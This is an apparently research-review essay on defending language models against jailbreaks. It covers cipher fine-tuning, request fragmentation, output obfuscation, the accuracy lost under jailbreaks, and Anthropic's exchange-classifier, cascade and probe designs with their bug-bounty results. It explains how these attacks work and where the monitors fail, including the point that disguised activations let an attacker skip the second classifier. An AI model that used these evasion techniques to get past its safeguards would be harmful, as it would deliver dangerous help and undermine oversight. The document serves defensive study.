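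The fine-tuned model decodes the text in order to answer, so the probe doesn't have to. Youstra and colleagues trained a single probe on activations from many fine-tuned copies of the model, taken at the last token of the question. They report an average detection rate of over 99%, but the rate was 96.8% on one of the three ciphers held out of training. On harmless tasks, the probe was right at least 99.6% of the time. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers, and adding a single family of ciphers to its training improved it sharply.

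Youstra and colleagues tested the cipher-trained models only on harmful questions, so their benchmark cannot establish that the probe detected harmful content rather than the cipher itself. A probe that flagged every ciphered message would have scored just as well. Blocking all ciphers may be acceptable on a fine-tuning service, where few customers need one.

He and colleagues later found that probes developed for ordinary models worked unchanged on models fine-tuned with character ciphers. They report an AUROC of up to 98.85%, meaning that the probe would score a random harmful example above a random harmless one about 99% of the time. This seems to conflict with the poor results Youstra and colleagues got from training on plain text alone. The two teams used different models, data and training methods, so either finding could depend on the setup.

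Youstra and colleagues did not test their probe against attackers who adapted to it. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, 2025) argue that any defence that judges training examples or messages one at a time has fundamental limits. Other researchers therefore examine the fine-tuned model as a whole. Egler and colleagues (*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, 2025) gave an AI agent the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent's best configuration detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%, across eight kinds of attack, including ciphers.

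*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on that gets a fine-tuned model to report what it has learned. The add-on identified the hidden behaviour in 57.8% of trials on average, and at least once for seven of nine ciphers, although it had not been trained on anything similar. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that works from the training data instead. It recovered harmful instructions from examples an attacker had written in cipher.

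## What disguise costs the attacker

A guarded model usually answers a disguised request less well than a plain one because it also has to recover the question and write its answer in disguise.

### Where the quality goes

Suppose a user of the service that forbids sourdough sends a question in scattered pieces and asks for the answer as a fable. The model might join the pieces wrongly and explain how to freeze the dough instead of how to let it rise. It might reconstruct the question correctly but make a mistake about the dough while writing the story. Even a correct answer can become useless when it is told as a fable. If "Leave it for four hours at 24°C" turns into "the child slept through a mild afternoon", the reader can't recover the time or temperature.

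These failures compound. If the model recovers the question 90% of the time, answers it correctly 80% of the time and disguises the answer without losing anything important 85% of the time, the user gets a usable answer in about 61% of attempts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85). A plain question to an unguarded model would get a correct answer 80% of the time.

That calculation assumes the steps don't interfere with each other, but they probably do. Language models do much of their reasoning in the text they write, so a model that has to disguise all of its text also has to reason in disguised text. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Guo, Sleight and Roger (2025) in which models struggled to reason in a cipher even though they could translate it accurately.

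Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured the loss from 28 jailbreaks and found that it rose with the number of tokens a jailbreak added to the prompt (rank correlation 0.69). The pattern held both among ciphers and among other attacks. They suggest that a complicated jailbreak competes with multi-step reasoning for the model's limited capacity, but they did not test this directly.

### Two attacks on Claude Opus 4

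Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss in model performance from two attacks that combined fragmented requests with output obfuscation. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult but harmless multiple-choice science questions, and had Claude Opus 4 reason through each question before choosing an answer.

GPQA questions have four options, so a model that understood nothing would still get about 25% right by guessing. Subtracting those guesses gives the share of real performance that survives:

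(score under attack − 25) / (normal score − 25).

| Condition | Score | Share of normal score kept | Share kept after removing guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Milder attack | 49% | 66% | 49% |
| Harsher attack | 32.3% | 44% | 15% |

Cunningham and colleagues report only the scores. The other two columns are calculated from them, and the last one assumes that a confused model guesses at random. If the model sometimes gives no readable answer, it scores below 25% on the questions that confuse it, and the correction overstates the loss.

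Neither attack used a disguise that depends on the prompt, such as calling reagents "food flavorings", so the test didn't measure how much that kind of disguise hurts the model's performance. The loss may be smaller, since a model that only renames a few things can still write ordinary English. The final answer to a GPQA question is also just one letter, so these scores probably reflect how well the model understood and reasoned, and are weak evidence of how much a page of instructions would lose when rewritten as a riddle.

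Developers can only conclude from the lower test scores that disguised answers are too poor to be dangerous if the loss is similar for all attacks, persists as models improve, and affects practical help as much as it affects the scores.

### From refusals to usefulness

Early jailbreak research mostly ignored the quality of the answers. Many researchers counted an attack as successful if the model simply didn't refuse. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic, and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They proposed a score that gives no credit for an empty answer:

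score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and a grading model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

A low score could mean that the model partly refused or that the jailbreak made it less able to answer well, so Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to isolate the second effect. They applied 37 jailbreaks to forbidden questions for Dolphin, which has no safety training to make it refuse, and to 171 harmless general-knowledge questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other tests tended to produce worse answers.

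This was the original evidence for a loss of capability, and it gave some support to the reassuring argument. But it was only a tendency across many attacks, and Souly and colleagues also found a few attacks that got detailed answers from well-guarded models.

### How much the loss varies between attacks

Graders can tell whether an answer sounds convincing more easily than whether it is right. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, 1,000 grade-school maths problems and some competition maths, and instructed or fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse all questions on the subject being tested.

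The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on the refusals Anthropic had already trained into the model. Maths problems were reworded to be about bombs or drug trafficking, and the model mostly refused to answer them. Because the odd wording might itself have made the problems harder, the experiment also included versions about unicorns and magic potions for comparison.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that an attack removes:

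tax = (U_base − U_jail) / U_base.

U_base is the accuracy of the model without the added refusals, and U_jail is its accuracy under attack, counting only the questions it answers. Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 baking questions right. Under a jailbreak, it refuses 40 and gets 30 of the other 60 right, so U_jail is 50% and the tax is (80 − 50)/80, or 37.5%. Because refusals are left out, the tax measures how good the answers are, not how often the attack gets one.

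Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks and measured the "jailbreak tax", the share of a model's accuracy lost under each attack. The tax ranged from close to zero to 92%, and attacks with similar success rates often had very different taxes. On grade-school maths, the highest tax for the 70-billion-parameter Llama was 91%, which would reduce its accuracy from 93.9% to about 8%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest drop in accuracy from any attack was 26%.

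The tax does not correct for guessing. The same Llama model normally scored 79.2% on the biosecurity questions, so random guessing would give a tax of about 68%, not 100%. The same loss of ability therefore produces a smaller tax on multiple-choice questions than on maths, where guessing hardly helps.

The largest losses came from attacks in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works. Souly and colleagues had ranked one of these attacks among the most effective. The two results are compatible if the attack yields answers that are detailed and persuasive but often wrong. A grading model would score such answers highly for their detail, but the mistakes would show up on maths problems. The same concern applies to the rubric scores in Anthropic's tests, because they count details.

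None of the eight attacks was designed to fool a separate output classifier, so the exact figures don't apply to output obfuscation. The variation still weakens the reassuring argument, because an attacker doesn't have to use an average jailbreak and can look for one that does little damage to the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the gap between their two attacks.

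However, the attack also has to get past the classifiers, and a disguise that does so can make the model less capable. Zhu and colleagues ran their jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology prompts guarded by Anthropic's latest classifier. Most of the attacks almost never got through. Some complex ciphers did so 52% to 92% of the time, though an exchange that the classifier allowed could still contain a refusal or a useless answer. With these ciphers, the model lost roughly a third of its performance on the harmless benchmarks. This tradeoff doesn't hold for every attack, since an automated one in the same study evaded the classifier with almost no loss.

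### Whether stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that larger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Across Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, the losses were similarly high for most attacks.

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in newer models. They tested five Claude models on five multiple-choice science benchmarks, mostly in biology. Under the 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost an average of 7.7% (7.1 points) when allowed its maximum thinking before answering.

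The choice of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which a model has to decode before it can answer. When Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three models, success at decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (0.793). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, so decoding is less of an obstacle for more capable models. The set also left out attacks that need a second model to rewrite the prompt, and those attacks had caused the largest losses in the Llama experiments.

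Thinking time may also account for some of the improvement. A model that can think before it answers can decode the question, solve it in plain language, and then disguise the answer.

The newer results are more relevant to reconstruction and output obfuscation, since most of the attacks came from experienced testers trying to beat deployed safeguards, and many hid both the question and the answer. The results also favor the attacker, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten wordings of the task for each jailbreak and benchmark and kept the best score. A real attacker, without the correct answers, would not know which wording to trust. But they also counted every question without a correct answer as a failure, including refusals, which would make the loss look larger than under the definition used by Nikolić and colleagues.

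A jailbroken model's remaining accuracy may be a more useful measure than the share it lost. If an older model scores 60% on a plain question and a newer one scores 90%, a jailbreak that removes a fifth of the newer model's accuracy still leaves it at 72%. Under the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, although Sonnet 4.5 did not get the extra thinking. Anthropic considers Sonnet 4.5 capable enough to need classifiers, so it would be odd to treat a jailbroken model as safe because its performance has dropped to that level.

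Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases, the structured arguments developers make that a model is safe enough to release, not rely on jailbreaks making answers much worse. This seems right for question answering. Although the evidence comes from one company's models and from harmless questions, a safety case that relies on this drop in quality has to show that it will occur, and these results make that hard to do.

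### What multiple-choice scores leave out

The loss in accuracy was larger on benchmarks that required more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark needed by comparing the models' normal scores with and without it. Reasoning added only one percentage point on a biology benchmark that mostly tests recall, and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. On average across the models, jailbreaks removed 12.0% of accuracy on the recall benchmark and 21.8% on GPQA. The researchers call the pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length.

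Jailbreaks might reduce performance even more on longer tasks, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues had a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carry out a multi-step task as an agent. A subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. This is the study's best evidence for the reassuring argument, and it suggests that multiple-choice tests can understate how much a jailbreak reduces performance.

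Multiple-choice tests can overstate how much disguise damages a model's answers, because they give no credit for an answer that is nearly right, whereas a person with some knowledge can often correct a small mistake. Anthropic's threshold for a harmful answer requires only half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. An attacker can also ask the same question several times and keep the most common answer. This helps if the errors are random, but not if the disguise makes the model misread the question the same way each time. Novices benefit least from these workarounds because they can't tell which answers are wrong.

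### A jailbreak that cost GPT-5.6 almost nothing

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test on much longer tasks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Each task can involve hundreds of tool calls, in which the model runs a program or command and reads the result.

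GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so it kept about 99% of its performance on the benchmark.

OpenAI had turned blocking off for that comparison, so 83% isn't the attack's success rate against the real service. In the initial internal campaign, when the attack also had to get past the safeguards, it solved 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI added further protections, it solved none. OpenAI later claimed that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those rates also measure whether an attack gets an answer, not how good the answer is.

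The CyberGym result conflicts less with Anthropic's 40% loss than it seems to. Anthropic averaged over several existing jailbreaks, whereas OpenAI picked the best one from an enormous search, using a measure of success that already favored jailbreaks that left the model able to finish the task. OpenAI does not explain how its jailbreak worked, so the jailbreak may not have disguised anything. OpenAI also sells the model it tested, though the UK's AI Security Institute likewise reported jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 that appeared to preserve its abilities. Together, these results show that an attack can leave a model's performance on long tasks almost intact, but they don't show that a reconstruction attack with a disguised answer can.

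Long tasks still give the defender a different advantage. OpenAI argues that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, performance falls and the attacker's effort grows exponentially. Even if each step independently had a 99% chance of passing the safeguards, only about 13% of 200-step tasks would finish without a block (0.99²⁰⁰). A block can make the task fail even when each answer is good. A universal jailbreak removes much of this advantage because the attacker can reuse it across turns.

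## Judging the question and the answer together

A dangerous answer can still be useful when disguised, so developers need filters that recognise it despite the disguise. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, a single model that scores the prompt and answer together. This took more compute, and most of their later changes aimed to reduce it without losing the protection.

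### How an exchange classifier works

An exchange classifier first scores the prompt on its own, as an input classifier does. If the prompt passes, the guarded model starts to answer, and the classifier scores the exchange again with each batch of tokens. Each new score is based on the whole prompt and everything the model has written so far. The service stops the answer as soon as one score is too high.

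With x for the prompt, y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer and τ for the threshold, the service releases the full answer only if

max over t of s(x, y₁ … y_t) < τ, for t from 0 to n.

The score at t = 0 is based only on the prompt because there is no answer yet. Rereading a long prompt for every batch would be slow, so the classifier can store its calculations for the prompt and reuse them, which is called prompt caching.

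Judging the question and the answer together helps directly against output obfuscation. When a library patron has the assistant call Marta "Elizabeth" and the ferryman "Darcy", the exchange classifier receives that instruction along with the answer, so it can score the answer differently from the same sentence about Jane Austen's novel. The classifier still has to apply the renaming, but this only requires looking up two names.

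A classifier that judges the question and answer together gets another chance to catch reconstruction once the model starts to answer. If the assistant writes that Marta marries the ferryman, the classifier can recognise the forbidden ending without joining the catalogue cards. If the assistant replies only "Yes, she does", the classifier still has to join them, though the reply indicates that they form a yes-or-no question.

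If a patron combines the two attacks, the classifier has to join the cards and also translate the names. It has all the text it needs, but it may not be able to do both.

Cunningham and colleagues found that their standard input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked well when they gave it the answer along with the prompt. They did not develop any special training for these exchanges.

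### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

To compare the designs, Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks. The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. Both systems learned from synthetic data based on a set of rules about these weapons, and both refused 0.1% of WildChat at their chosen thresholds.

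Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries against the two-classifier design (one per 53,000), and 2 in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier (one per 113,000). Four of the 13 jailbreaks got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and the testers said these took them 27 hours on average to find. Only one jailbreak did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the two-classifier design because a Haiku-sized model checked the answers instead of a smaller one.

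The rate of discovery fell by a little more than half, but the counts are too small to establish that the exchange classifier is more robust. Testers sent three times as many queries to the old system, so it would have produced more vulnerabilities even if both systems were equally good. In that case, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 226/921 chance, or 24.5%, of turning up in the exchange classifier's test. The average number there would be 3.7, and the chance of two or fewer would be

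P(X ≤ 2) = 0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25.

Cunningham and colleagues do not report this calculation, which is a conditional binomial test applied to their published counts. If there were no real improvement, a result at least this favourable would still occur about one time in four. The test also assumes that the vulnerabilities are independent, so the evidence would be weaker still if one tester turned a single idea into several successful reports.

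The two designs were also tested on different models, with the exchange classifier guarding Claude Opus 4 and the older pair guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers doubt that this matters much, because the 2025 work found that the system's robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. That seems plausible, but the change of model could have made the exchange classifier look better if Opus 4 refuses more requests itself, or worse if it is better at disguising its output.

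Classifier size is a bigger problem for the comparison. The old output classifier was smaller than Haiku 3.5, and Sharma and colleagues had already found that larger classifiers resist attacks better. Some of the improvement, if there was one, might have come from using a larger model rather than from also giving it the prompt. A test against a Haiku-sized output classifier would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one. The argument about missing context therefore supports exchange classifiers more strongly than these counts do.

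### The risk in reading the user's text

One reasonable argument for keeping the prompt from the classifier that checks the answer is that a jailbreak that gets past the input classifier might also get past any later classifier that reads the same prompt. For this reason, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) chose an output classifier for the open-source pipeline they built in *STACK*, which was inspired by Anthropic's first system. When they used a safety model designed to read both the prompt and the answer, they left the prompt blank.

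Suppose the library patron adds a long explanation that the director has approved the question for a staff quiz. An output classifier receives only the answer, which reveals what happens to Marta, and blocks it. An exchange classifier also receives the explanation and might lower its score because of it.

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If the same text fools both, up to 10% can. An exchange classifier uses a single model to check the prompt and then the answer, so it is probably closer to the second case.

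This objection is strongest for plainly worded answers, which an output classifier could have caught without the prompt. It matters much less for the answer about Elizabeth and Darcy, which an output classifier would miss anyway. A developer could use both kinds of classifier. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this as an extra layer, although they tested the exchange classifier alone to keep the system simple. McKenzie and colleagues also expect real services to include a classifier that reads both sides, for otherwise ambiguous cases. Their own pipeline hid the prompt from the output classifier, and they still found an attack that defeated the pipeline most of the time.

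### Checking only the suspicious exchanges

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues next built a cascade, in which an exchange classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first classifier can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users, because only the second can trigger a refusal.

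The first-stage classifier was about a third the size and cost of the second, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If the second-stage classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs about 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share the researchers report.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from the updated second-stage classifier rather than the two-stage design. Used alone, that classifier needed three times less compute than its predecessor.

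A cascade can't block an attack that its first stage misses:

P(blocked) = P(first stage flags) × P(second stage blocks, given a flag).

If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second blocks 90% of those, the system blocks about 88%. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 98%. The researchers therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

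Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 queries, or one per 114,000, almost exactly the rate for the single exchange classifier. Each took an average of 33 hours to find. None of them let testers get answers to all eight questions as detailed as those from an unguarded model.

But experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report this in a footnote, where they say the experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. They do not name the experts, or say how many universal jailbreaks there were or how long the search took. The paid programme had missed these attacks despite hundreds of thousands of queries, so its results don't show that a skilled team would fail too.

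### A classifier inside the guarded model

Even a small external classifier has to process the whole exchange itself. The guarded model has already processed the same text in order to answer, and a linear probe reuses that work. At each token, the probe multiplies the guarded model's activations by learned weights and adds the results together:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b.

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W holds the weights and b is a constant. The result z_t, called a logit, is positive when the probe estimates that harm is more likely than not. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the logit into a probability.

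Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, to estimate how much computation probes and external classifiers require. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version requires about 377,000 operations per token. An external classifier with 4 billion parameters requires about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

#### Smoothing the score

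A few high-scoring words can dominate a probe's score, as He and colleagues found. In the library, the word "ending" might do this in a harmless discussion of another novel. Because one high score is enough to stop an answer, the researchers train the probe on an average over the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M.

Suppose M is 4 and the last four logits are −3, −3, 5 and −3. The third token alone would give a probability of harm of 0.99, and the answer would stop there. The average is −1, which gives a probability of 0.27, so the answer continues. Logits of 2, 3, 2 and 3 average 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92, although none of them is as high as 5.

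The researchers used a window of 16 tokens and found that much shorter or longer windows worked less well. On a live service, they use an exponential moving average, which updates one running score by mixing in each new logit. This has a similar effect but requires storing only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 logits.

#### Weighting the loss

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the exchange before it is complete. Two answers may both begin "Mix flour and water", but only one may go on to the forbidden content, which here is how to keep a sourdough starter alive. If half of the answers with that opening are forbidden, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 from the first words. The opening is harmless in both cases, so the score should stay low until the starter appears.

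To allow this, the researchers give more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident that the exchange is harmful. With h for the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the loss that training tries to reduce is

L = Σ_t w_t × ℓ(h, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t / T) / Σ_u exp(z̄_u / T).

ℓ is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the probe assigns more probability to the wrong label. T controls how much more weight high scores get than low ones, and the researchers set it to 1.

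If a probe gives three successive smoothed scores of −3, −2 and 4, the weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997, so nearly all the loss comes from the last score.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.40 | 4.00 |

If the exchange was harmful, equal weighting penalises the probe for its low scores on the harmless opening, whereas the softmax weights hardly do. If the exchange was harmless, the softmax weights penalise a false alarm much more heavily than equal weighting does, which is appropriate because one false alarm stops the rest of the answer, however sensible the probe's other scores were. Giving confident low scores the same weight as confident high ones would not work, since it would again penalise the probe for confidently scoring a harmless opening as harmless.

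The probe made fewer mistakes with both changes than with either one alone. It also did better than probes trained on the running maximum, including the gradual version from Anthropic's 2025 system.

### How well the probe detects attacks

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work they hadn't used for training. When the probe used all the guarded model's layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. With all three classifiers set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe did better than the small first-stage classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, and a chemistry and biology filter will receive many of those.

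A weighted average of the probe and the Haiku classifier did better than either one alone. It also did better than an average of the two external classifiers, probably because the probe made different mistakes. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than the two external classifiers did. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which usually inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

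This difference may arise because the guarded model has already decoded the attack. To answer a question split across catalogue cards, the model has to join the cards, and its activations may then represent the whole question even if the question never appears in the text. An external classifier, which is a smaller model, would have to join the cards itself. Youstra and colleagues' work on models fine-tuned to use ciphers fits this explanation, since their probe detected messages that a separate model missed. But Cunningham and colleagues do not report how their own probe did on reconstruction or output obfuscation specifically, so this explanation is still a hypothesis for those attacks.

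Anthropic also claims that the probe is harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. But *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that attackers could disguise activations from a wide range of monitors, including probes, and still get the behaviour they wanted.

Length may be another weakness. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's attempts to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short inputs did not work reliably on long ones, and training on long inputs to get similar results raised the cost of training more than tenfold. This matters for reconstruction because an attacker can scatter the pieces through a large codebase. Cunningham and colleagues tested their own probe only on exchanges of up to 20,000 tokens,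 so those tests don't show how well it handles longer ones.

### The production system

In the final system, a probe replaces the first classifier of the cascade. It screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges combines both logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so a sufficiently confident classifier can clear an exchange that the probe escalated. But the classifier can't flag an exchange that the probe doesn't escalate, because it never receives it. An attacker who can disguise the activations well enough therefore doesn't have to evade the classifier. The two detectors make different mistakes, but the cascade benefits from this only on the exchanges that the probe escalates.

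Cunningham and colleagues used this system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability | Compute, relative to the old design | Refusals on production traffic |
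|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 53,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 113,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 114,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower overhead. Anthropic estimates that the total would be roughly 1% if the system were applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers.

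The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is no evidence that the final system is better than the cascade. If the final system were no more robust than the original pair of classifiers, the probability of a result this good would be about 0.15 by the same binomial test.

Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one. The probability of a gap this large in their favour by chance is about 0.045, which is somewhat better evidence for the newer designs as a group. (These figures, too, are calculated from the published counts and do not appear in the paper.) But from the cascade onwards, the researchers also let testers send queries without using up credits, which probably led them to send more. That would lower the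 number of vulnerabilities per query even if the filter had not improved.

Other changes make it hard to say which system had the easier test. The researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and grading rubrics to practise on, and raised the top reward to $35,000. They also reduced the reward for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions. The rubrics should have helped the testers, but the smaller rewards may have discouraged them from reporting partial successes, some of which would have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities.

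The paper reports no expert attack on the production system like the one that broke the cascade. Anthropic's January 2026 statement that no tester had yet discovered a universal jailbreak applies only to the attackers who had tried.

### Two baselines for refusals

The production system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a month-long shadow deployment from December 2025, in which it scored real traffic without blocking it. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%.

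Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own two-classifier system. Compared with that rate, the drop is only about 32%, from 730 refusals per million requests to 500. This second baseline is fairer for judging the new architecture, because the two-classifier system had already benefited from other improvements since 2025. The original rise of 0.38 points was also not statistically significant.

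The production system also refuses more traffic than the two intermediate designs did. Moving from the cascade to the probe raised refusals from 360 to 500 per million, an increase of nearly 40%. The probe's false alarms on scientific questions might explain part of this, but the rates come from different periods, and users' questions may have changed as well. For most services, the extra refusals would be a small drawback compared with an eightfold reduction in compute, but they may not be small for a chemist who gets many of them.

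### The same design against cyberattacks

Anthropic later used this design for cybersecurity. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released that June, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a classifier that helps judge whatever the probe escalates. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a false alarm usually leads to a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

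Cyber tasks can involve hundreds of steps, so the safeguards have to judge a long series of actions. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. The delay suggests that the early steps often looked acceptable. The runs made no attempt at disguise, so the result measures how much prohibited activity the safeguards cover but gives little evidence of how well they resist attacks.

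In a public bug bounty that tested the safeguards, participants had made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they found two that each worked on a single, simpler task that also had legitimate uses. A private competition with 2,000 submissions produced no successful jailbreak.

These results have important limits. The public participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself. They also could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do.

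Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, and could run the target model for up to 400 turns per attempt. It completed 5% of the tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. Anthropic points out that some of these tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, so it does not treat the 5% as a sign of serious weakness.

The UK's AI Security Institute made faster progress than the bounty participants. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to individual questions about offensive techniques. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task, but the testers could not reliably complete whole tasks. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released Fable 5. It warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt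 its methods to a new kind of test.

Another outside tester, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files, and did not succeed. It found that the classifiers responded to individual keywords and also to the overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. An exchange classifier should behave this way against a reconstruction attack, though this was a short test on one task.

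### What a new patch costs

Retraining a classifier against a new attack can make it block more legitimate work. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported that they could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

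Anthropic had already accepted many false alarms for Fable 5. It deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past the threshold reaches low-risk material first. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so part of the model's resistance to jailbreaks came from a stricter threshold rather than a better ability to distinguish attacks from ordinary work.

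Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than for Claude Opus 5. In a revised version of the automated test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Gray Swan, a security company, ran its own automated attacker on 200 requests for information and got useful answers to two, both on topics with legitimate uses.

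Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete, working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 blocked, and Anthropic attributes some of the reduction in false alarms on defensive work to this change. Fewer false alarms at similar robustness therefore don't show, as they normally would, that the classifier became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

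## Whether a filter weaker than the model can ever be reliable

Testers found at least one high-risk vulnerability in each of Anthropic's four designs. Two theoretical papers argue that some of this weakness is unavoidable in principle, however much extra training the filters get. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can reliably determine what an answer means if the reader may know how to decode it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that a filter with much less computing power than the model it guards cannot catch every dangerous prompt. Both papers contain proofs, so the main question is how closely their assumptions match a real service.

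### Judging what a program will do

Checking an answer's meaning is harder than checking it for banned words, which a simple program can do. Glukhov and colleagues begin with a case where no general method for checking meaning exists.

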